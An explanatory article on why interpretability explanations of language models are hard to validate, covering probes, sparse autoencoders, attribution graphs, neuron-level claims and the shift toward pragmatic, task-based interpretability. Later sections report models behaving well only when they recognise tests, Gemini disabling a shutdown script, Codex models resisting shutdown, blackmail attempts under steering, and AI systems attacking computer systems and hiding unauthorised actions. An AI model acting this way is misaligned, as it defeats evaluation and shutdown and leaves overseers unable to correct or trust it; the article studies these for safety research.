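# Why explanations of large language models are hard to validate

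## What an explanation of a language model claims, and why it is hard to check

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers train it by starting with random numbers, called weights, and adjusting them over an enormous number of examples until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network should follow to reach a prediction. Interpretability research tries to work out those steps afterwards. It produces explanations, which are simpler descriptions of what a model computes, offered as the reason for some of its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks inside the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

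A researcher who proposes such a translation usually has no ground truth, or independently known correct answer, to check it against. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI systems. They point out that a ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was supposed to supply. They also found no standard procedure that researchers use instead.

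### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with about eight billion weights, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Every layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, usually called an MLP, transforms each token's vector by itself. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so if $x_l$ is the vector on entering layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

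$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l .$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) gives the attention step as $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine how much weight each earlier token gets, $V$ holds the content to pass along, and $d_k$ is a scaling constant. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

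A model's activations are the numbers at an internal point for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can read every activation exactly, but nobody can read off what it means. One entry of the vector after layer 18 may be 0.43, and neither the weights file nor the training code records what that number stands for. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka repeat Chris Olah's comparison of the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, in which every instruction is legible but the programmer's variable names are gone. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code that could be consulted in a dispute.

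### The basic methods

Researchers mostly start from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and they call such a direction (or a single unit that plays the same role) a feature. The simplest way to look for one is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To test whether a model represents the fact that a city is in Texas, one could collect the activations at a few thousand city names, label each name as Texan or not, and fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for the Texan ones. If the probe also does well on new cities, the information is present in the activations, but as Naseem notes, the model may not use it later.

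Individual units make poor features, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading account of why this happens is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Two dimensions are enough to see how this could work. Place three features at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),\quad d_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}).$$

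When only $d_1$ is active, a reading along $d_1$ gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives $-\tfrac12$, which a later layer can discard because it is negative. When all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when none are active. So the scheme works only when few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a separate network, which researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations. For each activation $x$ it computes a list of non-negative strengths $f_i$, typically many more of them than $x$ has entries, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. In the standard form, training minimises

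$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i ,$$

with the directions held to unit length. The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises the use of many directions, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Take the activation $(1,0)$ from the example above. It equals $d_1$ alone, and it also equals $1.5\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 + 0.5\,d_3$. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ for the single direction and $2.5\lambda$ for the mixture, so training favours the single direction. The activation by itself is compatible with either. What decides between them is a preference for sparsity that researchers put into the objective, on the bet that the model works that way too. Afterwards they look at the texts on which a direction is active and give it a name such as "Texas".

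Probes and SAEs only read a model's activations. Other methods change an activation during a run and record what happens to the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of experiments on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives two examples. Given a first line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model had a representation of "rabbit" active before it began the second line, and it ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" part, the new line ended in "habit". Removing a component's contribution like this is called ablation. Researchers can also ablate a component by setting it to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input. When they added the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Adding a direction to the activations to change what a model does is called steering.

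Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the model. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a prompt about the capital of France, stores an activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the matching prompt about Italy. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about the country, and the model uses it.

Researchers combine such results into a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define a circuit as a subgraph $(V_C,E_C)$ of the network's graph $G=(V,E)$ of units and weighted connections, with $V_C\subseteq V$ and $E_C\subseteq E$. In one of Anthropic's circuits, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates features for Dallas being in Texas, which connect to a separate representation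 of Austin as the capital of Texas.

### Three claims without an answer key

A researcher who explains a language model may be making a claim about what a component represents, which algorithm the model runs, or why it gave a particular output. Each claim would need a different kind of ground truth to check it.

The first kind of claim is about what a model represents. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its position on several circles, one for each of several divisors. Each position is the remainder after division by that divisor, so 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5, at 7 on the circle for 10 and at 17 on the circle for 100. The ground truth for such a claim would be a list of the quantities the model tracks and where it stores each one. Variable declarations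 provide that list in ordinary software, but a trained model has none because no person assigned its variables. Researchers can label the inputs, and a probe needs those labels, but they describe the text rather than what the model represents. A direction that lines up with the label "Texas" on every test sentence might stand for Texas, the American South-West, or a cluster of words that appear around Texan place names.

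Goodfire also describes an algorithm. According to the company, Llama finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Layer 18 does the addition separately on each circle. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 for the divisor 2, 4 for 5 and 4 for 10. Together with a less precise reading on the circle for 100, they identify 14. This account need not conflict with two others. MIT research, as summarised by the physics and AI institute IAIFI, describes numbers as lying along helices, and Anthropic found two parallel paths in Claude, one for the approximate size of a sum and one for its last digit.

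To check an explanation, one would want a specification of the program the model has learned, but training does not produce one. Training rewards the right output, however the model computes it. A memorised table of sums, the carrying method from school and arithmetic on circles all give 95 for 36 + 59, so a developer who looks only at the answers cannot tell them apart. Goodfire's researchers also intervened on the model, steering the activations along the circles, and saw the predicted month change to match. They disclose in a footnote that they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". Such a strong intervention shows that the later layers can respond to the circles, but not how much those layers depend on the circles at their natural size.

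Why a model made a particular decision is a separate question from how it solves a whole class of problems, and answering one can leave the other unanswered. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features behind Claude's answer "Austin" with California features, the answer became "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step mattered. Ground truth for an explanation of that answer would be a record of what made the difference on that run. In one sense such a record exists, because every activation is available, but it includes everything the model computed, and we can't read off from it which part counts as the reason. The reason also depends on which alternative the answer is compared with. The Texas step explains why the answer was Austin and not Sacramento, but contributes little to explaining why the model gave only a city's name and not a full sentence. Anthropic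 also acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the visible mechanism may be an artefact of the tools.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, people can easily accept one because it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers had been conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model reached it.

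An explanation can be plausible without describing what the model did, as the sum 36 + 59 shows. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method that children learn: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That method is correct, but when the researchers traced Claude's computation, they found the two parallel paths and no sign of the procedure it had described. They guess that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do sums separately, under pressure to get the answer right.

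The verdict that Claude's explanation is false rests on another explanation, the one from the tracing tools, which also can't be checked against a known correct answer. It is better supported than Claude's account only because interventions back it up. To be certain that an explanation is false, one has to construct the case, as Jacovi and Goldberg did. They imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly based its answer. The system highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would be false in every instance. An explanation can therefore be useful and persuasive without being faithful, and a study that measures only how well users perform would not detect the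 difference.

The evidence on how often this happens outside thought experiments is mixed. *ICE* (2026) compared measured faithfulness with how well the highlighted words matched human reasons, using a dataset of sentence pairs called e-SNLI. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04, which is effectively zero. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation for explanations that models wrote in sentences, with GPT-4o judging plausibility, but cautions that the sample was small. Larger and instruction-tuned models tended to do well on both scores, so the correlation may come from general ability. If so, it would not help anyone decide which of two explanations from the same model to believe. The faithfulness scores in both studies are also proxies for something that no one can observe directly.

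Collecting more human judgements does not help with this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. On a website that accompanies the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the German research centre DFKI applies the same point to test data. If the way the data were produced fixes a single valid reason for each label, comparing an explanation with that reason can test faithfulness, provided that the model learned to use it. If annotators supplied the reasons, the comparison tests plausibility, because it measures agreement with what people expect. Dembinsky and colleagues use heat maps over a picture of a bird to illustrate the problem. A map that highlights something odd may come from a bad explanation method, or from a good method applied to a model that relies on the wrong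 part of the picture, so discarding the map may mean discarding evidence of a fault in the model.

In ordinary machine learning, labelled test data can settle which of two models is better. Someone who builds a spam filter sets aside 2,000 messages that people have already sorted. If one filter gets 1,940 of them right and its rival gets 1,880, there is little room to dispute which sorts that kind of mail better. The labels existed before either filter and don't depend on them. Interpretability methods can also be scored on held-out data, but those scores don't establish that an explanation is correct. A probe's accuracy on new cities shows whether a property can be recovered from the activations, and an SAE's reconstruction error on new text shows how much of the activations its directions account for. Both scores could be good even if the model never uses the directions that the probe and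 the SAE found. Researchers can also build a model around a known mechanism and test their methods on it, which gives them a correct answer to check against for that model.

For real models, the nearest thing to a held-out label is the result of an intervention that the explanation predicted in advance. This makes the verdict depend on which interventions one admits. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) writes the dependence into its definition, which covers explanations that assign relevance scores. Such an explanation is faithful only relative to a family of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$, and it has to meet two conditions:

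- **Agreement:** the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions in $\mathcal{I}$ to within $\xi$.
- **Validity:** the interventions produce states that the model met in training, or for which its developers explicitly regularised it.

The tolerance addresses a complaint by Jacovi and Goldberg. They wrote that any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and they therefore wanted degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. The validity condition is strict enough that steering at many times the natural magnitude, as in Goodfire's experiment, would presumably not meet it. The definition also doesn't specify which family of interventions to use, so two researchers who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a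 thesis largely about faithfulness, still calls it an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

Researchers hold three main views on what could make an explanation trustworthy. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, still aims to understand fully how neural networks work, so an explanation is trustworthy if it recovers the mechanism. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that it has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for an explanation's real purpose. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes the choice between these two views as a current debate in the field and finds something missing in both. The third view treats an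 explanation as a statistical inference from limited data, which needs what any other estimate needs, such as a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with chance. The three views disagree on six questions: whether a behaviour has one correct explanation; whether current scores distinguish learned structure from random structure; whether explanations still hold when the prompt, random seed or method changes; whether results from tests with planted answers apply to real models; whether anyone can check explanations in words; and whether explanations outperform simpler methods in practice.

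## The case for recovering the full mechanism

The ambition to recover a network's whole mechanism comes from research on image recognition. Around 2020, Chris Olah and a team at OpenAI were reverse-engineering InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers had built in 2014 to classify photographs. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes such a network in terms of features, weights and circuits. In the simplest case, a feature is a single neuron (a unit that outputs one number) that responds to something people can name, such as a car, a curve or a floppy ear. Weights connect features into circuits. A car detector, for example, might have large positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of the picture and a wheel detector in the lower part. Someone who has read those weights can predict that a picture with the wheels above the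 windows will activate the car detector less, and if it doesn't, this account of the circuit is wrong.

*Zoom In*, the team's 2020 article, made three claims that other researchers could test: networks contain understandable features, weights join these into understandable circuits, and the same features and circuits recur in different networks. Olah compares this recurrence to anatomy in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*. Networks with different designs and training data seem to share many circuits, just as animals share many body parts. Recurrence is useful when there is no ground truth. If curve detectors turn up in every vision model a team examines, they are less likely to be a pattern someone read into one network. This support is indirect, though, because researchers who bring the same tools and expectations to every network could make the same mistake in each.

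Superposition made this work hard to extend, because when a neuron mixes unrelated features, the weights between neurons no longer describe how one concept feeds into another. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presented resolving superposition as the foundation for everything else his team hoped to do. The wider aim had broad support, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and MIT. By the end of that year, three of them, Bilal Chughtai, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, had also co-written *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains DeepMind's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The disagreement is therefore recent, and it divides people who had been working on a shared list of problems.

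### Why partial understanding may not be enough

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, measures progress towards full understanding by whether researchers find circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful than earlier ones. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he takes seriously the objection that less ambitious work produces useful results sooner. He answers in part that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on in a model.

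Suppose a model refuses to write malicious code in every test its developer runs. It may have learned that such code does harm, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Both mechanisms produce the same refusals, so more tests of the same kind won't show which one the model learned, but inspecting what the refusal depends on might.

A partial explanation could answer a particular question about a model, if somebody thought to ask it. The argument for a complete explanation is that ruling out a mechanism requires more than finding one. One well-tested circuit is enough to show that a model contains a certain mechanism. To show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, researchers would have to account for everything that could influence what it writes, because whatever they leave unexplained could contain one.

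This reasoning also sets a very high standard for explanations. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If only a nearly complete account can rule out a hidden mechanism, then moving from 0.01% to 10% would be an enormous scientific advance but still give little assurance. A nearly complete account may also be impossible. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's own worry that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

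### Tracing one output with attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit from Dallas to Austin came from a method called attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set it out in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers first train a more readable replacement for the model's MLP steps. It resembles an SAE, but where an SAE rebuilds its own input, the replacement predicts what the MLP will output. Leaving out the fact that one feature can contribute to several layers, the output $m_l$ of the MLP at layer $l$ becomes

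$$m_l = \sum_i f_i d_i + e_l .$$

The $d_i$ are learned directions that people can try to name, the $f_i$ are their strengths, and the error term $e_l$ is whatever the replacement gets wrong on this prompt. The researchers add $e_l$ back in so the altered model gives exactly the original output. They also hold the attention weights at the values they had on the prompt. With both in place, the influence of one feature on a later one is its strength multiplied by a constant, and the influences on any feature add up. The graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each influence. Researchers prune the weak influences and follow the rest back from the output to the words of the prompt.

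Error terms are also nodes in the graph, but they have only outgoing arrows because the method can't trace what produced them. As a hypothetical example, suppose the feature promoting "Austin" and every feature upstream of it get 70% of their input from named features and 30% from error nodes. Researchers can then trace only 49% of the influence back two steps through named features, and 34% back three steps. Even a modest error at each step can leave most of a long computation unexplained. The method also holds attention fixed, so the graph shows which information an attention step moved but not why the model attended to a particular word.

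The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. In one such test, they swapped the Texas features for California ones and the model answered "Sacramento". A successful swap supports the arrows involved but doesn't explain the error nodes. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants the full mechanism, even if the visible part holds up well. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried the method on a mechanism researchers already had an account of, so they could at least compare the graph with that account.

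### Training models with few connections

An attribution graph always leaves some doubt about whether the replacement model works the way the original does. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model itself. They trained small transformers in which nearly every weight had to be zero, so each unit could connect to only a few others. This leaves far fewer paths to search for circuits. If every unit takes input from 1,000 units in the previous step, a billion paths lead back three steps from any one of them, compared with 125 if every unit takes input from five.

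To isolate a circuit, the researchers chose narrow tasks with a clear right answer. In one, the model has to close a quoted string in Python code with a single or double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it. They searched for the smallest set of units that let the model still do the task to a chosen standard when all the other units were fixed at their average values. That shows the circuit is sufficient for the task. They also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, to check that the model then failed. The circuit for quotation marks was small enough to read by hand. Early units respond to the presence of a quotation mark and to its type, and a later attention step locates the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

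These are among the cleanest circuits anyone has extracted from a language model, but a sparser model predicts text less well than a denser one of the same size. A larger sparse model makes up some of the loss, but training it takes far more computation than training an ordinary model that performs equally well. OpenAI also built these models to be readable, so their circuits alone don't show that an ordinary model matches quotation marks in the same way. Even in the sparse model, a different circuit might pass the same two tests.

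### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

Attribution graphs and weight-sparse training both assume that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, who worked on InceptionV1 with Olah and is now at Goodfire, used to share this assumption. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

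Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* had presented it as a textbook case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron appears to respond to several unrelated things. When Cammarata looked again for what the images had in common, he saw a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also reacts to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

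The pool table and the negative response to round things are better evidence for "V shape" than the original pair, cats and cars. Any two pictures have something in common, so a description that covers both cats and cars is easy to find. "V shape" also covers the two additional cases, which no one would have predicted from "cats and cars". A stricter test would define a V shape first and then score the neuron on new images. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and his claim is about why the two share a neuron.

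Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example. He attributes the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 to the network's architecture. When he retrained the network with more recent design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

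Instead of superposition, he proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns to detect new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons are legible, a list of what each neuron does could leave out features that are spread over several of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives some evidence for this. It applied SAEs to InceptionV1's early layers, which researchers had studied more closely than almost anything else in the field. The SAEs found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

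### Why 90% and 1.7% are not comparable

The essay attracted most attention for its figures on language models. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that he has since randomly sampled 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

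A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In recent models the activation is a product of two readings of the incoming vector $x$,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),$$

where SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. Since the second factor can have either sign, so can $a$. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides separately, so a neuron with one job on each side goes down as two clean poles even if the jobs are unrelated.

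The criterion changed as well. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count behind the 2023 figure: GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons. This standard is demanding because a description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as what it is mainly for. Suppose that in every 1,000 words, a neuron fires at strength 10 on one mention of the *Titanic* and at strength 1 on 200 words about other voyages. Most people would say that it has one main function, but the description "fires on the *Titanic*" accounts for less than half the variance because there are so many weak activations. The neuron would therefore fail the 2023 test, though it could easily pass the 2026 one.

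The GPT-2 XL sample removes one difference, since it goes back to the same model. With 500 neurons, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain a jump from 1.7% to 70%. The better tools of 2026 and the looser criterion may each explain part of it, but the published figures don't show how much. One could find out by scoring the new descriptions with the old rule. The blogger thezvi, who calls the work solid but in some ways overstated, makes the same basic point about the comparison. Cammarata says in a footnote that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He included a number because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

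### The dispute over "one job" and completeness

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not think it changes the big picture much.

Cammarata describes one neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they were "pr" words too. That neuron responds to one thing by any standard, and anyone can repeat the check. His neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" responds to one thing only if a shared history of growth is enough to unite the two. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that two or three meanings in one neuron should count as a group because they are similar from the network's point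 of view. But nobody has independent access to that point of view. Unless researchers decide in advance what would count as an unrelated pair, an ingenious researcher can find a link between almost any two meanings.

Nanda's other objection applies even if every label is correct. He worries that understanding some of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires in combination with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. This also explains how Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, just as a dictionary that defines nine words in ten doesn't give its reader an understanding of everything written in the language.

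Cammarata's essay offers an answer of sorts. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each entry constrains the others, and suggests that the whole network may be easier to understand than a chosen part of it. He treats "deception" as only a starting label for fine structure that people will have to discover by examining the network. He also raises the idea, which he marks as highly speculative, that reading neurons and circuits might be most of what interpretability needs.

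### The technical paper and later tests

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rather than the model in the audit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The paper groups a neuron's activations by the role they play in circuits, instead of asking whether the neuron stands for one concept. It finds that most neurons have either one role or one that far outweighs the others, but acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

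The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because the description "ships" would do well against it even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*. In a harder simulation test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then filled in the activations that the description predicted for its strong firings, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures, which a judgement about whether two meanings are related does not.

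Another way around the problem of definition is to ask what a neuron adds to the model. Whatever activates it, a neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts asking who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, which is good evidence against arbitrary packing of concepts in a neuron's output. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even a well-understood neuron is a small part of the explanation.

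In Goodfire's paper, Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts on each pass, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. If so few neurons account for most of the model's performance, a full explanation looks more feasible because it has fewer neurons to cover. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss at the same 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results come from a first post by a little-known group, and nobody appears to have replicated them yet. If they hold, larger models need a longer explanation for every token, even if each neuron is perfectly clear.

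An average loss is also a poor measure of rare behaviour. Removing the weak activations could remove a mechanism that matters on one prompt in a million without changing the 2.9%, and Nanda's objection is about such rare mechanisms. The post by inneratom-ai does not test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but the group says it will test this next in a separate labelling study.

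## The case for judging explanations by their use

The importance of a 2.9% rise in loss is hard to judge when nobody has worked out what a smaller rise would allow researchers to do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same difficulty in 2024, when it found SAE designs that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, says it was unclear how to interpret the improvement. Suppose a new design cuts the error from 10% to 8%. That helps only if researchers can do something at 8% that they couldn't do at 10%, and they can't learn that from the error alone. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

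The team learned more when it started asking what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were good for. SAEs did well at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but did worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Reconstruction error could not have revealed this difference, because an SAE has the same error whichever task it is used for.

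The team argues from this experience that researchers without ground truth can easily fool themselves, and may spend months on a mistaken idea before anything contradicts it. A measurable task can expose the mistake sooner, if its outcome doesn't depend on how they interpret the model. The team compares two pieces of evidence about a model's awareness that it is being tested. One is that an SAE feature affects the output and appears, from the texts that activate it, to represent that awareness. The other is that steering with a direction made from test-related prompts increases how often the model resorts to blackmail. The team considers the second better evidence because anyone can count the blackmail attempts, whereas the first relies on someone's interpretation of the feature.

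### From a final aim to a simple method

The procedure starts with a final aim, which the team calls a North Star. It should be a step towards making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) turn out well. One example is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can measure progress on that directly, because those models don't exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task where success would make the researchers more confident that they have made progress towards the aim.

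The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend, and the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took one pair of contrasting prompts, along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and computed the difference between the activations they produced. They then subtracted that difference while the model took the tests:

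$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{user}}, \qquad x' = x - \alpha v .$$

Here $x$ is an activation during the test, $x'$ is its replacement, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With this change, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model, and no SAE-based method did better than the single pair of prompts. But 8% is not necessarily the rate at which Sonnet would misbehave with real users. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened, but lists it as a possibility researchers have to check.

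After choosing a task, researchers first try the methods that take the least effort. These include prompting, steering, probes, and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers can also force the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. DeepMind followed this order when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

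Gemini could not both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown instruction, and it sometimes gave priority to the problems. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused rather than trying to preserve itself. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They did not examine its activations, so their explanation identifies which part of the situation the behaviour depended on, but not how the network weighed the two instructions. The explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research group that ran follow-up tests, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

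Researchers should develop a more complicated method only when the standard ones have failed on the task. They should then find out what went wrong, refine the method, and compare it with the standard ones. The team says it would be delighted if full reverse engineering produced a complex method that verifiably worked, but it asks researchers to judge such work, like any other, by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how small its approximation error is.

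### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's post, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's earlier focus as a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact to produce behaviour. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is working on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic science on how models think and generalise from their training.

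Lindsey's first reason is that safety work already needs interpretability, both to catch misbehaviour and to predict how training will shape a model. Models have also become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Finally, AI systems including Claude have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", or what in the situation led it to act that way.

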